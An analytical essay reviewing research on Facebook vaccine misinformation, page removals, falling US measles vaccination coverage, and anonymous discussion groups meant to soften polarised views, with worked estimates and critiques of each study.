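Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand supplied the missing exposure data in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, which appeared in Science in 2024. They estimated how much links on Facebook had lowered Americans' willingness to get a Covid vaccine during the first three months of 2021:

impact = views × effect per view

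VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two survey experiments that measured how vaccine content affected people's willingness to be vaccinated. In the first, 8,603 people reported their willingness, saw either a neutral post or one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked, and then reported it again. A single debunked item lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. The second used 90 widely shared articles and another 10,122 people.

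The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harms people's health. False headlines did more damage than true ones, but whether a headline was false made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for the suggested harm. Whether it came from a mainstream or low-quality outlet also made no significant difference.

According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), Allen, Watts and Rand then used people's ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 links. They combined these predictions with Facebook's view counts.

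Links that fact-checkers had flagged received 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. Facebook had about 233 million American users, so a rough version of the calculation is:

8.7 million ÷ 233 million ≈ 0.037 flagged views per user

0.037 × −1.5 ≈ −0.06 percentage points per user

The published estimate for flagged stories, based on the more detailed predictions, was −0.05. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* (2024) reports an estimate of −2.28, 46 times as large, for unflagged stories that still made the vaccine look harmful.

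The unflagged stories were less persuasive per view, but many more people saw them. In *Essays on Understanding and Combating Misinformation at Scale*, Allen (2024) estimates that mainstream articles about rare deaths after vaccination received hundreds of millions of views. If unflagged sceptical stories had 500 million views, or about 2.1 per user, a drop in vaccination intentions of only 1.1 points per view would produce the published result.

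One Chicago Tribune article had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. Its headline accurately reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a Covid vaccine and that health officials were investigating. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but people who read only the headline could easily conclude that the vaccine had killed him.

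### How far to trust the estimate

The multiplication assumes that a person's tenth alarming headline does as much damage as the first. If the first few have most of the effect, as they do when people hear a false claim repeatedly, the true total is smaller. Survey participants also had to look at a headline and were asked about their intentions soon afterwards, whereas a mother scrolling through her feed may barely notice it or may forget it before she books an appointment.

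Other gaps make the estimate too low. It covers only links shared publicly more than 100 times, so it leaves out videos, photos, text posts and links that circulated only in private groups. VaccineNation therefore calls the result a lower bound, but the surveys' artificial conditions could still make the total too high.

Posts that fact-checkers flagged also got few views partly because Facebook reduced their distribution. The study doesn't show that false posts would have been harmless if Facebook hadn't done this.

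Nor does it show how much of the damage came from ranking. If researchers knew the links' amplification compared with some baseline feed, they could estimate:

impact of ranking = total impact × (1 − 1 ÷ amplification)

Nobody outside Meta has figures for how much ranking increased the views of these links to sceptical stories. If ranking doubled the views, it would account for half of the stories' impact. If it increased them by 20%, it would account for a sixth.

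The researchers estimated that about 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without this content. A fall of 2.3 percentage points in vaccination intentions among 233 million users comes to about 5.4 million people, so the estimate implies that a little over half of the people whose intentions changed also changed their behaviour. This step has the weakest support because the researchers didn't observe who got vaccinated. The decisions were also mostly made by adults considering a new vaccine for themselves, and parents may react differently to an old vaccine for a baby.

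Similar claims about childhood vaccines are circulating now. CEDMO's *Measles threat downplayed in posts misrepresenting vaccine safety* (2026), a fact-check by the news agency AFP, examined a claim that measles vaccines were linked to 1,700% more deaths than measles since 1995. The claim used real reports from a US vaccine safety database, but a report that someone died after a vaccination doesn't show that the vaccine caused the death. Vaccination has made measles deaths so rare that a few unrelated deaths among millions of vaccinated children can outnumber them. Unlike the Tribune's headline, this claim is false, but a worried parent who checks it will find that the database exists.

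### Time on social media and false beliefs

*The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, September 2026) seems to point the other way. The study followed two panels of Americans. One began with 1,400 people and ran for about two months around the 2020 election. The other began with 1,200 people and ran from December 2020 to June 2021, with questions about Covid. Software recorded the websites and apps that many participants used, giving usable data for 624 people in the election panel and 1,010 in the Covid panel.

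Before each survey, the researchers chose news stories that were getting high engagement on social media and turned their main claims into short statements, some true and some false. Participants rated each statement on a six-point scale from "definitely true" to "definitely false". The researchers used these ratings to score how well participants told true statements from false ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Participants averaged around 0.75.

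People who spent more time on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram did not score significantly lower in either panel, and neither did people who called a platform their most important source of news. People who reported using YouTube more scored very slightly better, as did those who reported using Twitter more in the Covid panel, but the association disappeared when the researchers used the tracking data.

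The study is strong evidence against the idea that time on the big platforms makes most people much worse at recognising false news. It followed the same people over several months, so it could account for fixed differences such as education, which are easy to mistake for effects of social media in a single survey. It also tracked actual use instead of relying on people's poor memory of how long they spend online.

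It can be right without contradicting Allen, Watts and Rand. Suppose the mother sees the Tribune's headline and a survey then asks whether a healthy doctor died two weeks after a Covid vaccine. She answers "definitely true", which is correct and raises her score, but the headline may also have made her less willing to get vaccinated. A test of whether people can recognise false claims can't detect the effect of a true but misleading one.

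The study also measured how long people used a platform but not what they saw there, so an hour of recipes counted the same as an hour in an anti-vaccine group. The statements came from widely circulating stories, so they probably didn't include rumours that spread only among mothers interested in natural remedies. The study did not test vaccination intentions or vaccination itself.

The Covid panel would have had too few heavily exposed parents to study separately. If 5% of its 1,010 members had a baby, and 4% of those parents belonged to an anti-vaccine group, the panel would have included about two such parents. Li and colleagues found no broad effect, but they say that social media could still harm some groups and that a small number of people see a disproportionate share of false information.

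Experiments in which people leave Facebook come closer to isolating a cause, but their results are also mixed. Li and colleagues recount that people who stopped using Facebook for a month in 2018 became less accurate about politics. In a similar experiment in 2020, people who left knew less about the news but were modestly less likely to believe three false claims.

### Measles and school exemptions

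A small average effect can matter a great deal for measles if the affected families live near one another. In a kindergarten of 60 children, five more refusals would reduce coverage from 95% to about 87%. Communities generally need more than 95% coverage to prevent measles from spreading.

The United States had recorded 6,943 confirmed measles cases in 2026 by 3 December, the most in any year since 1991, according to Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026). Twelve people had died and 775 had gone to hospital. Earlier totals come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2026).

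| Year | Confirmed measles cases |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,274 |
| 2023 | 59 |
| 2024 | 285 |
| 2025 | 2,289 |
| 2026, to 3 December | 6,943 |

Nearly two thirds of the 2026 cases came after 6 August. *Measles Update* (Parkinson, 2026) reports that on 17 November the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the measles elimination status the country had held since 2000.

About 97% of the cases were in people who were unvaccinated or whose vaccination status was unknown. That group includes babies too young for their first routine dose and people whose records nobody could find, so the figure doesn't measure how many refused the vaccine.

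The CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners*, updated in August 2026, shows that 92.4% of kindergartners had completed the MMR series in the 2025–26 school year, down from 95.2% in 2019–20. The share with an exemption from at least one vaccine rose from 3.6% to 4.2% in a year, to about 155,000 children. Medical exemptions have not risen since 2019–20, so religious and personal exemptions account for the whole increase, according to Georgetown CCF's *New CDC data shows increase in vaccine exemptions and less vaccine coverage* (2026).

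MMR coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points in the same year, much less than exemptions rose. Some of the new exemptions may belong to families whose children would have missed the MMR vaccine anyway, or who objected to a different vaccine. In a statement (2026), the CDC emphasized the small decline and said that overall rates "remained high". That description is reasonable for a single year, but it omits the 2.8-point fall since 2019–20.

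The two figures also reflect decisions made at different times. Children usually get their first MMR dose soon after their first birthday and their second between four and six, while parents generally claim an exemption around the time a child starts school. For most children in the 2025–26 figures, the first dose was due around 2021. Babies whose parents joined Crunchy Moms soon after it started in 2025 will mostly enter kindergarten around 2030, so the 2025–26 figures provide little evidence about that group's effect.

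### Causes other than recommendations

About 280,000 kindergartners had no record of completing the MMR series. At least 125,000 of them had no exemption, a minimum that assumes every exempt child was in this group. The CDC doesn't report why these children lacked a record. Some parents may have refused the vaccine without filing for an exemption, but others may have lost a record, fallen behind during the pandemic or had trouble getting to a doctor. Changing Facebook's suggestions would do little to help a family that can't get an appointment.

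Political leaders have also changed what parents hear and what the law allows. Axios' *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026* (2026) notes that the latest decline coincided with controversial changes to vaccine policy by the Trump administration. Early in 2026, the CDC's principal deputy director, Ralph Abraham, described losing measles elimination status as the "cost of doing business" and emphasised personal freedom, according to CIDRAP's *US measles cases soar to 588 so far this year* (2026). Dayton Daily News' *National childhood vaccination rates fall again as exemptions set another record* reports that Texas made school exemptions easier to get even though it had been at the centre of the 2025 measles outbreak. Such a law can raise exemptions without changing anyone's mind, because parents who already objected can get them more easily.

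Distrust of vaccines is also much older than Facebook. Maxmen and Gounder (2024), in *4 Ways Vaccine Skeptics Mislead You on Measles and More*, describe politicians, podcast hosts and social media figures repeating decades-old arguments. Some people's distrust may begin in childhood. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a five-decade study in which vaccine-hesitant people reported more trauma and adversity as children. Such people may be more receptive to an anti-vaccine post, but the post didn't create their distrust.

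Parents could also find this material without a social media recommendation. *Parental Online Information Access and Childhood Vaccination Decisions in North America* reports an analysis of Google searches for neutral words such as "vaccine" and "immunization", in which 24% of the first ten results on the American version of Google were anti-vaccine. Of the anti-vaccine sites in that analysis, 88% promoted alternative treatments such as homeopathy as better than vaccination. A similar mix of subjects surrounded parenting pages on Facebook.

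Parents can also become more willing to vaccinate when measles spreads nearby. New Mexico had 99 measles cases in 2025, and MMR uptake rose by 55% during the state's response, according to CIDRAP's *As US measles cases top 1,300, report details last year's outbreak* (2026). Fear of measles, easier access to the vaccine and public outreach may all have contributed. Many of those who got vaccinated had probably been putting it off rather than firmly refusing it.

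## What removals and official banners achieved

Facebook tried to limit vaccine misinformation in two main ways during the pandemic. It placed banners on some pages, directing readers to a health authority such as the CDC or Britain's National Health Service. From November 2020, it also removed many more anti-vaccine posts and pages. Both measures aimed to change what people saw, and seeing misinformation can be the first step toward missing a vaccine.

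### Where the banners appeared

Restrepo and colleagues checked which pages on their map carried a banner at the end of 2020. They found banners on 39% of anti-vaccine pages (about 195), fewer than 2% of the 644 neutral pages (at most 12) and none of the 64 mainstream parenting pages, which had about 3.7 million followers between them.

Outsiders don't know how Facebook chose the pages, but it would have got this pattern by picking those that mentioned vaccines most often. Such a rule sends official advice mainly to people who already distrust officials. Restrepo, Moreno and colleagues (2022), in *Softening online extremes organically and at scale*, report that anti-vaccine communities ridiculed the banners. One joke involved clothing sizes, and the researchers think it probably caught the attention of many mothers. (Elvira Maria Restrepo led this study, while Nicholas Restrepo led the one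 on parenting pages. Both worked with Neil Johnson.)

Banners on parenting pages might not have helped much either. A mother looking for a purée recipe could easily ignore a Covid banner, or wonder why it was on a baby-food page. The researchers found a gap in coverage, but they can't say what filling it would have achieved, because they recorded where banners appeared and not whether anyone clicked on them.

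Facebook removed few pages on the map before November 2020. During that time, anti-vaccine pages moved closer to one another and to neutral pages, including parenting ones. Restrepo, Moreno and colleagues conclude that light intervention doesn't work. But they couldn't compare these results with what would have happened without banners, and the pages might have moved even closer together in that case.

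### How other pages replaced the ones that disappeared

Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, date the policy change to 18 November 2020, when Facebook removed "Stop Mandatory Vaccination", one of its largest anti-vaccine pages. In December, Facebook announced that it would remove false claims about Covid vaccines and accounts that repeatedly posted them, and in February 2021 it extended this policy to all vaccines.

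Many anti-vaccine pages then dropped out of the 20 pages with the highest betweenness centrality, and other anti-vaccine pages replaced them. Restrepo, Moreno and colleagues call this a "self-repair effect". They count a page as removed if Facebook deleted it or if its managers made it private.

A network of five pages shows how this can happen. A, B and C are anti-vaccine pages, and P and Q are parenting pages. A has links with all four of the others, and B also has links with P and C. To get from Q to any other page, a post has to go through A. A post going from P to C can take either A or B. A therefore gets full credit for three pairs of pages (Q and P, Q and B, Q and C) and half the credit for a fourth:

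betweenness of A = 1 + 1 + 1 + ½ = 3.5

The table shows what happens if Facebook deletes A and the manager of Q later likes B instead.

| Page | At first | After Facebook deletes A | After Q likes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (anti-vaccine) | 3.5 | – | – |
| B (anti-vaccine) | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| C (anti-vaccine) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P (parenting) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q (parenting) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B takes first place as soon as A disappears, although nobody has made a new link. The removal has done some good at that point, because Q no longer has a route to any anti-vaccine page. The network recovers only when Q's manager likes B.

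B is at the top of the ranking in both cases, so a ranking can't show whether a network is repaired or damaged. A top 20 also contains 20 pages no matter how many Facebook deletes. The researchers describe the change as a rewiring, but a count of new links between neutral pages and the surviving anti-vaccine pages would be better evidence for that.

Illari and colleagues followed the network until September 2023 and found that the betweenness scores of its top pages had risen by 8% to 140%. These increases may not mean the network recovered, because a page's score can also rise when other routes disappear, as B's did.

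### Half the links gone

By June 2025, the network had shrunk considerably, according to the latest update by Illari and colleagues.

| Class | Pages lost since November 2019 | Share of pages lost | Share of links lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine | 168 of 501 | 33.5% | 52.3% |
| Neutral | 177 of 644 | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Pro-vaccine | 37 of 211 | 17.5% | 33.8% |

Illari and colleagues nevertheless describe the network's structure as intact and predict that more spending on the same measures will almost certainly have no significant effect on it. They rely largely on how the map looks, with anti-vaccine pages still mixed in with neutral ones and pro-vaccine pages at the edge. But a network that lost half its links at random would look much the same on a map, even though it would take longer to get from one page to another.

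The loss of links could matter a good deal to parents. A conspiracy theory that travels from a conspiracy page to an alternative-health page and then to a parenting page needs two links. If 48.5% of neutral pages' links disappeared at random, only about a quarter of these routes would have survived:

0.515 × 0.515 ≈ 0.27

Facebook's policy probably doesn't account for all 168 of the lost anti-vaccine pages, since people also abandon or close pages. If anti-vaccine pages had disappeared at the same rate as pro-vaccine ones, 88 would have been lost without the policy, leaving 80 attributable to it. Using the rate for neutral pages instead, only 30 would be attributable to the policy. The surviving pages of all three classes were still posting in the first half of 2025.

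### Removing every anti-vaccine page

In *Losing the battle over best-science guidance early in a crisis*, the team had also simulated deleting every anti-vaccine page from the network. Pro-vaccine pages still didn't become central, and they expected ideas from alternative-health communities and social movements to fill the gap.

They considered this result valid only in the short term because the simulation didn't let the remaining pages make new links. In the five-page example, deleting A, B and C leaves the two parenting pages with no links, and what their followers see next depends on which other pages the pages' managers like.

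Pro-vaccine pages could also become more important to parents without becoming central to the whole network. The team counted 107 links between parenting pages and anti-vaccine, pro-vaccine or alternative-health pages, of which only 19 (18%) were with pro-vaccine pages. Deleting every anti-vaccine page would leave 32 links and raise the pro-vaccine share to 59%. Parents would have no more medical advice than before, but much less would compete with it, at least until page managers made new links.

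### Vaccines mixed with climate and elections

After the emergency phase of the pandemic, the pages on the map increasingly discussed other subjects too. For *Rise of post-pandemic resilience across the distrust ecosystem*, Illari, Restrepo and Johnson (2023) searched the pages for keywords about Covid, mpox, abortion, elections and climate change between May and October 2022. Pages that posted about all five topics together had 19.9 million followers, more than the pages with any other combination. Parenting pages were closely connected with alternative-health pages and discussed many of the topics.

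Illari and colleagues, who studied the network up to September 2023, put the audience of pages covering all five topics at 35.5 million. This total can jump when one very large page mentions a fifth topic, so it doesn't necessarily mean that many more pages had begun covering all five. Eleven of the 20 pages with the highest betweenness centrality covered at least three of the topics. Across the whole network, though, the number of topics a page covered was only weakly correlated with its betweenness (0.121, which explains about 1.5% of the variation).

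A quarter of the pages were about a particular place, such as a town or state. Among pages that covered all five topics, most of the worldwide ones were neutral on vaccines, while most of the local ones opposed them. A mother who follows a local page for election news might therefore also see posts against vaccines. If Facebook deletes only the false vaccine posts, she still follows the page and may still trust the people who run it.

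However, the keyword searches can't measure distrust, because they counted a page as discussing elections whether it reminded parents where to vote or called the result fraudulent.

The researchers concluded that campaigns against misinformation should combine topics, and tested this in a simulation of messages such as fact-checks. A campaign could stop a page from discussing a topic, but the page might start again, with a probability equal to the share of its connections still discussing it. If three of a page's four connections were still active, it had a 75% chance of restarting. Campaigns on several topics at once worked much better. This partly reflects the restart rule, since silencing a page's connections at the same time lowers its chance of restarting. Real parents may keep discussing a topic after seeing a fact-check.

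### An evaluation using posts and engagement

Broniatowski also works at George Washington University and has published with Johnson, but his team used different data and methods. On 15 November 2020, just before the removals, they used CrowdTangle, Facebook's search tool, to select 216 pages and 100 public groups that mainly discussed vaccines. They used the previous year's data to forecast weekly posts and total engagement (likes, other reactions, comments and shares) if nothing changed, and compared the forecasts with what happened up to the end of February 2022. Pro-vaccine pages and groups helped them separate the effect of the policy from that of events such as the arrival of Covid vaccines.

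By the end, Facebook had removed 37 of the 114 anti-vaccine pages and 28 of the 92 anti-vaccine groups. The next table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals for engagement in brackets.

| | Posts compared with forecast | Engagement compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | −51% | −27% (−72% to +90%) |
| Anti-vaccine groups | −68% | +33% (+5% to +69%) |
| Pro-vaccine pages | −28% | −22% (−31% to −12%) |
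| Pro-vaccine groups | +15% | +9% (−3% to +23%) |

Anti-vaccine groups had about a third as many posts as forecast but a third more total engagement, so each post drew roughly four times the expected engagement. Broniatowski and colleagues suggest that people who wanted this content moved to what remained of it. Their simulation matched the data best when they included this assumption.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that the removals didn't work. For anti-vaccine pages, the interval is so wide that engagement could have fallen by almost three quarters or nearly doubled. The increase in anti-vaccine groups did not differ significantly from the change in pro-vaccine groups, of which there were only eight. The forecasts also couldn't account for how much people would argue about vaccines once they could get them, so engagement might have risen far more without the removals.

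The remaining posts didn't become more accurate. On anti-vaccine pages, the odds that a post was about severe reactions to Covid vaccines were 41% higher than forecast. The researchers think page managers favoured claims too new for Facebook to have rules about. Moderators face a similar problem with true but misleading stories.

Broniatowski and colleagues blame Facebook's architecture, which gives people several ways to find the same content. People who run an anti-vaccine page can link it to similar pages and use it to run groups. Members can post the same link in several groups, so other copies remain if Facebook deletes one. Reactions to the remaining copies then help them rise in people's feeds.

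After the removals, the odds that a post on an anti-vaccine page linked to another such page fell by 70%, but the remaining links still joined the pages into one cluster. It also became less common for pages and groups to repeatedly post the same link within 33 seconds of each other. The removals split the network of pages and groups that coordinated in this way into separate pieces, but new groups then reconnected them.

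Their evidence about the feed is less convincing. After Facebook stopped counting angry reactions in its ranking in September 2020, anti-vaccine posts got fewer angry reactions and more of other kinds. The researchers take this as a sign that users found a way around the change. But the weights Facebook gave to reactions didn't become public until 2021, so most users couldn't have known that angry reactions no longer counted. Facebook may have started showing people fewer posts that made them angry.

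Illari and colleagues cite Broniatowski's work as independent confirmation that Facebook's measures failed, but in the same paper they say his conclusions are in doubt because of their own team's objection to CrowdTangle. These positions are inconsistent, although the two teams did find a similar rate of removal, about a third of anti-vaccine pages.

### The case for removal and the objections

Total engagement may be the wrong test of whether removals protect parents. A committed opponent of vaccines whose favourite page disappears can search for another, but a mother who follows only a baby-food page will probably see an anti-vaccine post only if someone shares it or Facebook recommends it. If removals mainly reduce this accidental exposure, they can help her even if committed opponents remain just as active.

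The evaluation by Broniatowski and colleagues supports this only indirectly. On anti-vaccine pages, the odds that an engagement was with a post linking to another anti-vaccine page were 90% lower than forecast, compared with 39% lower for the equivalent links on pro-vaccine pages. Fewer people were therefore probably following links from one anti-vaccine page to another. Shares would be better evidence about parents elsewhere on Facebook, because they carry a post to people who don't follow the page, but the researchers counted them together with likes, comments and other reactions.

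The main objections to removal are that it can restrict free expression, be applied by mistake and push users to other platforms. A page on the George Washington University maps could count as anti-vaccine because of 2 of its latest 25 posts, and deleting the page would also delete the other 23. Parents also need to be able to describe a bad reaction to a vaccine, and a moderator usually can't tell whether such a story is true. Supporters of removal can reply that misinformation puts babies at risk of measles, and babies have no say in what their parents read.

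Mistakes are hard to avoid when most posts follow the rules. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 posts about vaccines break them, and that Facebook's software catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

correct removals = 200 × 0.90 = 180

mistaken removals = 9,800 × 0.02 = 196

More than half of the removals would be mistakes, even though the software judged 98% of the posts correctly. Kate Bilowitz of Vaccine Talk complained about this kind of error. Broniatowski and colleagues found that 12 pro-vaccine pages had also disappeared, but they didn't establish how many of them Facebook had removed by mistake.

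Some people also follow a banned page to another platform. Links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab, which have looser rules, became about three times as common on the anti-vaccine pages and groups that Broniatowski and colleagues studied. YouTube and Twitter were tightening their own rules at the time, so Facebook's removals were not the only cause. According to *COVID vaccine stigma*, anti-vaccine accounts partly recovered by changing platforms or allying with anti-government groups.

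Restrepo, Moreno and colleagues warn that parenting communities had begun to establish an additional presence on other platforms, where they could encounter more extreme audiences. On Gab, for example, "save the children" was a popular slogan among QAnon supporters. Parents who move could therefore be worse off. But most new mothers use Facebook, not Gab, so a page that moves there loses much of its access to people who weren't looking for it.

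### Meta's policy since January 2025

Meta accepted many of these objections in January 2025. It announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, which users write and which appear only if people who usually disagree with each other find them helpful. It also said it would stop scanning automatically for less serious violations and wait for users to report them. The company estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals might have been mistakes.

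Facebook used to show posts to fewer people when fact-checkers rated them false. A Community Note adds information to a post but does not reduce its distribution. Meta kept some of its rules on vaccine claims, but relying on user reports to enforce them works poorly in a group whose members mostly agree with the claims. When the Guardian flagged more than 50 posts from Crunchy Moms, nearly all stayed online.

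That investigation can't show how much difference the new policy made, because the group started after Meta announced it. A better test would compare how many views false health posts got before and after the change, in the United States and in a country where fact-checking continued. Outsiders can't run this test with CrowdTangle, the tool Broniatowski and colleagues used, because Meta closed it in August 2024.

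Flagged vaccine links got 8.7 million views on Facebook over three months in early 2021. As a rough illustration, suppose Facebook's measures had cut views of these links by 80%. Without the measures, the links would have had 43.5 million views. That is a large increase in exposure to false claims, but still fewer views than the Chicago Tribune got for one accurate article about a doctor's death.

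## Small anonymous discussion groups with mixed views

Restrepo, Moreno and colleagues proposed getting people with different views to talk to one another, instead of more banners or removals. Facebook would not have to delete anything or decide which claims were true. The aim is softening, which means that people's stated views move away from the ends of a scale, though they need not agree. This scheme brings individuals together, whereas peer reassurance would have linked parenting pages with calmer pages.

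### How a group works

Suppose Facebook invites the mother to take part. She rates her support for vaccines as 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Software puts her in a group with four people whose ratings span the scale, such as 0, 3, 8 and 10. Nobody knows anyone else's name or rating. All five get the same short prompt and type messages to one another. With no moderator or time limit, the conversation can wander or turn sarcastic, and one person may dominate it. It usually ends within an hour. When she leaves, she rates her support again, and the researchers compare her two ratings.

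The researchers settled on five people per group after debriefing earlier participants, because many members of a larger group might just watch.

Facebook could skip the first question, since the pages people follow already show roughly where they stand. It could invite followers of linked anti-vaccine, neutral and pro-vaccine pages. In their 2023 paper, Illari and colleagues say that a group's views soften as long as its members come fairly evenly from all three kinds of page.

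Restrepo, Moreno and colleagues think that even a nearly random selection would produce fairly varied groups. That is doubtful for vaccines, because most people on the George Washington University map follow neutral pages. If Facebook picked five followers at random, the chance of getting at least one from an anti-vaccine page and one from a pro-vaccine page would be:

1 − 0.913⁵ − 0.850⁵ + 0.764⁵ ≈ 0.18

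Facebook would therefore have to seek out people with strong views and put them in groups with everyone else.

### The pilots

The researchers ran several experiments, each with nearly 100 unpaid volunteers. Many took place in Colombia, where institutions were keen to help. One cohort was students and staff at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, another was pupils at a rural high school, and a third was businesspeople in a large city. The researchers mainly asked volunteers whether they supported the peace agreement proposed after Colombia's decades of guerrilla war. They had tried other questions, but more volunteers left immediately when asked those.

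Views softened on average in every cohort, and generally more in groups with a wider range of views. The preprint charts the shifts but doesn't give a numerical average. The team's later simulation work reports that about a third of participants moderated their views. The researchers also repeated the experiment offline and got similar results.

People willing to spend an hour discussing politics with strangers for no pay may be unusually open to other views. The researchers also closed any group with fewer than three active members, so the results leave out the conversations that failed.

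A bigger problem is that the preprint describes no control group of people who answered the question twice without a discussion. *Softening online extremes using network engineering* (Restrepo, Moreno and colleagues, 2024), the version published in IEEE Access, calls the experiments "small pilot studies" that provide "preliminary insights". Its abstract doesn't mention a control group either.

### Softer answers without a discussion

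People who give an extreme answer to a question tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if nothing has happened in between. Suppose that 100 people have views that never change. On a scale from 0 to 10, 20 of them are at 2, 60 are at 5 and 20 are at 8. They answer the same question twice and never talk to one another. Mood or careless reading makes each answer 2 points too low or 2 points too high, with equal probability.

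| First answer | People | Their average second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 |
| 7 | 30 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 |

The 20 people who first answered 0 or 10 move 2 points towards the middle on average, and half of them give a milder answer the second time. This is regression to the mean. Someone who answers 0 probably has a low opinion and also erred downwards by chance, and that error often doesn't recur.

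Regression to the mean could also explain why the more varied groups softened more, because a varied group contains more people with extreme first answers. The offline version doesn't rule this out, because it compared answers before and after in the same way. It tested whether the software caused the softening, but not whether the discussion did.

Researchers can partly avoid the problem by looking at everyone's answers together. In the example, ten people answer 0 the second time too. About five of them gave a different answer the first time, but the overall spread of answers stays the same. A narrower spread after a discussion would be better evidence that views had softened, although the spread can also narrow without any discussion.

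In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) measured how much people's answers change without discussion. They analysed two large online events run with Meta, one about the metaverse in 2022 and one about generative AI in 2023. The organisers randomly assigned people either to discuss the issues in small groups or only to answer the survey twice. Software moderated the groups, giving each speaker up to 45 seconds at a time.

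The researchers measured softening by how strongly high first answers tended to fall and low ones to rise. Completely random answers would score about 0.71, and the invented example, in which nobody changes their mind, scores 0.51.

| | Discussion | Survey only |
|---|---|---|
| Softening, 2022 | 0.591 | 0.582 |
| Softening, 2023 | 0.564 | 0.526 |
| Change in the variance of answers, 2022 | −4.0% | −6.8% |
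| Change in the variance of answers, 2023 | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which disagreement rose, 2022 | 39% | 3% |
| Questions on which disagreement rose, 2023 | 9% | 2% |

The first four rows give the result for the median question. When Goyal and colleagues compared the discussion group with the survey-only group question by question, discussion typically added only 0.019 to the score in 2022 and 0.048 in 2023. Without the survey-only group, the discussions would have seemed to soften views a great deal. The discussion participants also had balanced briefing materials and a panel of experts, which the scheme tested in Colombia does not include.

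The Colombian pilots may still have had an effect, since the groups were anonymous and the subject mattered more to people than the metaverse did. But readers can't tell how much of the softening would have happened anyway.

### Anonymous chats between Democrats and Republicans

Better evidence that anonymous discussion can moderate views comes from a randomised trial. Combs, Tierney and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*, invited Democrats and Republicans to test a new chat app, without mentioning politics in the invitation. The app paired each person with someone from the other party, gave them both gender-neutral pseudonyms, and asked them to discuss immigration or gun control over a week. People in the control group wrote an essay on the same prompt.

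Several days after the chats, everyone took a health survey that seemed unrelated but repeated the original political questions. The researchers built an index from 21 measures of people's positions on the issue and their feelings about the two parties. Comparison with the essay group let them account for regression to the mean and the effect of simply thinking about the subject.

The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more the people who chatted moderated their views than the essay writers did. The trial included 1,419 people, and the estimates are for those who completed at least ten exchanges.

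| | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.22 | 0.04 to 0.41 |
| App showed the partner's real party | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.46 |
| App falsely showed the partner as being from the same party | 0.26 | 0.05 to 0.48 |
| App didn't show a party | 0.15 | −0.06 to 0.36 |
| Republicans | 0.38 | 0.10 to 0.65 |
| Democrats | 0.09 | −0.16 to 0.33 |

An effect of 0.22 would move someone from the middle of the essay group ahead of about 59% of that group. This is useful for a few messages a day, and the effect lasted at least several days. In the Colombian pilots, people answered the second question as they left the discussion, so the results can't show whether the milder view lasted until the next morning.

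The version of the app that didn't show a party is the closest match to the Colombian scheme, which keeps people's views secret. It had the smallest effect of the three, and that effect was not statistically significant. The trial was too small to establish that hiding the party made the chats less effective, but it offers little support for keeping views secret.

Combs and colleagues also note that their participants were willing to install an unknown app and talk to strangers. They warn that larger groups may behave differently from pairs, because members of one party may team up against the other. Staff moderated the app, and users could block or report their partners. People whose partners wrote more politely tended to moderate their views more, but the researchers had not assigned politeness at random, so they couldn't tell whether it caused the change.

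### Discussion can also harden views

Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers on discussion and polarisation, in which roughly as many papers reported an increase in polarisation as a decrease. Discussion among people who already agree can make their views more extreme, which is a good reason to mix the groups. But mixing doesn't always bring views closer together. In the 2022 event, answers spread further apart on 28 of the 71 questions after people talked in randomly assigned groups.

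Those discussions still changed people's views, but not reliably towards the middle. Goyal and colleagues also ranked people's answers from lowest to highest. On 69 of the 71 questions, discussion reshuffled this ranking more than answering the survey twice did.

Other research from Colombia is less encouraging about divided societies. Ugarriza and Trujillo-Orrego (2020), in *The ironic effect of deliberation*, concluded from two experiments that even good discussions can push attitudes in either direction. They argue that reconciliation between hostile groups depends on people saying things that create empathy, which a well-reasoned debate doesn't ensure.

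Leaving the groups without any structure may also be a mistake. In *When War Adversaries Talk*, Ugarriza had 342 former left-wing guerrillas and right-wing paramilitaries discuss politics under three sets of rules. Groups that had to reach a consensus argued in a more reasoned and less self-interested way than groups that voted or talked freely. The experiment compared the quality of discussion, so it is only indirect evidence about softening views.

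Software could provide some of this structure cheaply. Illari and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tessler and others in which an AI system wrote statements on behalf of groups, drawing on more than 5,000 participants in Britain. Participants preferred these statements to ones from human mediators, and their views moved towards a common position. However, those groups were working towards a shared statement, while the scheme for softening extremes deliberately avoids seeking agreement.

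### When one end of the scale is right

Restrepo, Moreno and colleagues argue that their results should carry over to vaccines because the peace discussions had a similar mix of reasoned argument, distrust, anger and fear. The comparison is plausible as far as tone goes, but people can reasonably disagree about how much justice to give up for peace, whereas the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism is false. A group of five parents without a moderator may include nobody who can explain why the claim is false.

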